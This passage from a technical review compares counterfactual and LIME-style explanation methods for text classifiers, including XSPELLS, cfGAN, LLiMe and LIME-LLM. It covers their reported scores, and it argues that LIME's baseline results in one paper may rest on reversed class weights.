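| SEDC | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 12–31 |
| Growing Net | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 1–11 |
| Growing Language | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 34–88 |
| Polyjuice | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 29–82 |
| XSPELLS | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 16–219 |
| cfGAN | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 1 |

XSPELLS did better than the paper's title suggests. It averaged 0.85 over all nine combinations, the highest of the six, and was far ahead on spam. Delaunay and colleagues say the spam data is difficult because of its special characters and informal spelling. WordNet probably lists few replacements for text-message abbreviations.

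But this measure doesn't require the counter-exemplar to resemble the input, so a method that returned any real text from the other class would always score 1.00. XSPELLS changed the texts more than any other method in the study, which is consistent with the off-topic sentences Cai and colleagues got from it. Growing Net's counter-exemplars stayed much closer to the input.

Delaunay and colleagues also used a GPT language model to estimate how natural the sentences were. XSPELLS scored about the same as Growing Net and Growing Language, so its generator did not clearly improve fluency over replacing single words. The measure is questionable, though, because cfGAN scored best despite turning "This is one of Polanski's best films." into "this is one of shot kingdom intelligence' s all", while Growing Language only replaced "best" with "worst".

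XSPELLS was also the slowest method on several combinations. Strangely, it took much longer with the random forest and the simple network than with DistilBERT, so the times may reflect the experimental set-up as much as the method. cfGAN took about a second per text, but it first needed more than an hour of training on each dataset.

The study supports its main conclusion, that transparent methods are often good enough for short texts, but it doesn't show that opaque methods are bad in general. Growing Language itself relies on a language model for its replacements. Delaunay and colleagues left out MICE, which fills in masked words with a large pretrained model, because it needs too much computation. They acknowledge that plausible counter-exemplars require outside knowledge of language, from either a language model or a resource such as WordNet.

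### Large language models as generators

The autoencoders in these experiments are small by current standards. They learned English from 200,000 reviews or fewer, and they sometimes output a placeholder for words outside their vocabulary. A large language model (LLM) writes fluently without any training on the user's texts. Reproducing the input, the requirement the VAE failed to meet, is also almost trivial for an LLM, because the input can be included in the prompt instead of being compressed into a vector.

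Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025) use an LLM to improve LIME's explanations. Their method, LLiMe, also looks for the edits that would most influence the black box's decision, and they claim it gives richer explanations than LIME, with good counter-exemplars. The developers of a rival method say that LLiMe has the LLM paraphrase the input freely to create the neighbours, and that about 30 are enough.

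Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object that a free paraphrase changes too much at once. If the LLM rewrites "the desserts were very bland." as "I found the puddings tasteless", the label might change because of any of the new words or the new structure. Their rival method, LIME-LLM, controls these changes.

1. It chooses which words to keep and which to mask, using a different combination for each neighbour.
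2. It has the LLM fill the gaps and copy all the other words exactly.
3. For ten neighbours, the prompt tells the LLM to preserve the label. Masking "bland" might give "the desserts were very dull."
4. For another ten, the prompt tells the LLM to change the label and forbids synonyms for important masked words. The result might be "the desserts were very good."
5. It labels the 20 texts with the black box and fits a weighted linear regression, with a one for each word kept and a zero for each word replaced.

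This combines LIME's control over individual words with a generator's fluency. The user can also check that the LLM copied the right words.

### The scores reported for LIME-LLM

Mihaila and colleagues explained a BERT classifier's decisions on 50 texts each from SST-2 (film reviews), HateXplain (hateful or offensive posts) and CoLA (ungrammatical sentences). People had marked the important words in each text. The score is the ROC-AUC, the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one. Ranking the words at random would give 0.5.

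| Explainer | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| LIME-LLM with GPT-4.1 | 0.578 | 0.550 | 0.578 |
| LIME-LLM with Gemini 3 Flash | 0.682 | 0.659 | 0.544 |

LLiMe beats LIME on two datasets but does worse on film reviews. On HateXplain it produced no valid explanation for 86% of the texts, probably because the LLM's safety filters blocked the paraphrases, so its score there may be based on as few as seven posts. One original purpose of XSPELLS was to explain why a platform removed a hateful comment, and a generator that does not produce such comments is of little use for that.

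LIME's scores look wrong. Its score of 0.255 on CoLA means that it ranked the marked words systematically below the others, whereas an explainer with no signal would score about 0.5. Mihaila and colleagues say that broken sentences give no signal on CoLA, but that would not explain a score so far below 0.5.

The signs of LIME's word weights may have been reversed. Unless the user specifies a class, LIME's library explains the class numbered 1. That class is "acceptable" in CoLA and "normal" in the usual numbering of HateXplain, but all the tested texts belonged to other classes. Words that supported the actual decision would then get negative weights. On SST-2, where half the texts were positive, correct and reversed rankings would roughly cancel out and give a score near 0.5, which is what LIME got. If the signs were reversed, LIME's scores should be about 0.66 on HateXplain and 0.75 on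 CoLA, higher than those of LIME-LLM with Claude. This is a guess, because the paper says that LIME ran with default parameters but not which class it explained. Until someone checks, the reported gains of 34% to 135% over LIME are unreliable.

### The objection applied to language models

An LLM is far larger and more opaque than a DAAE, so the original objection applies more strongly. The table also shows that the score depends on which LLM is used. On film reviews, replacing Claude with GPT-4.1 lowers the score from 0.681 to 0.578, which removes more than half of LIME-LLM's advantage over random scores. Mihaila and colleagues call the method robust because it scores higher than LIME with every LLM. But no LLM is best on all three datasets, and a user has no obvious way to choose between them for a new task.

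LIME-LLM also adds a second neural network, which measures how similar each neighbour is to the input in meaning. When fitting the surrogate, it weights each neighbour by the average of this similarity and word overlap with the input. On CoLA, weighting by word overlap alone scored higher, at 0.622 against 0.598.

More subtly, LIME-LLM's built-in assumptions about which words matter can affect the scores. When it tries to change the label, it preferentially masks words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. Suppose the black box's confidence in "negative" is 0.99 for the original desserts review, stays at 0.99 when "dull" replaces "bland", and drops to 0.05 when "good" does. The surrogate treats both replacements the same, because it records only that "bland" is missing. If half the neighbours without "bland" come from prompts to change the label, the average confidence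 falls by 0.47. If four-fifths of them do, it falls by 0.75, so "bland" looks more important even though the classifier is the same.

The black box still provides a check, since "bland" would get a score near zero if replacing it never changed the output. The greater risk is that LIME-LLM will give too little weight to words that matter only to the classifier, such as "sausage". Mihaila and colleagues' test couldn't detect this, because it measured agreement with people and used only texts that BERT had classified correctly, which left out the mistakes that such words cause.
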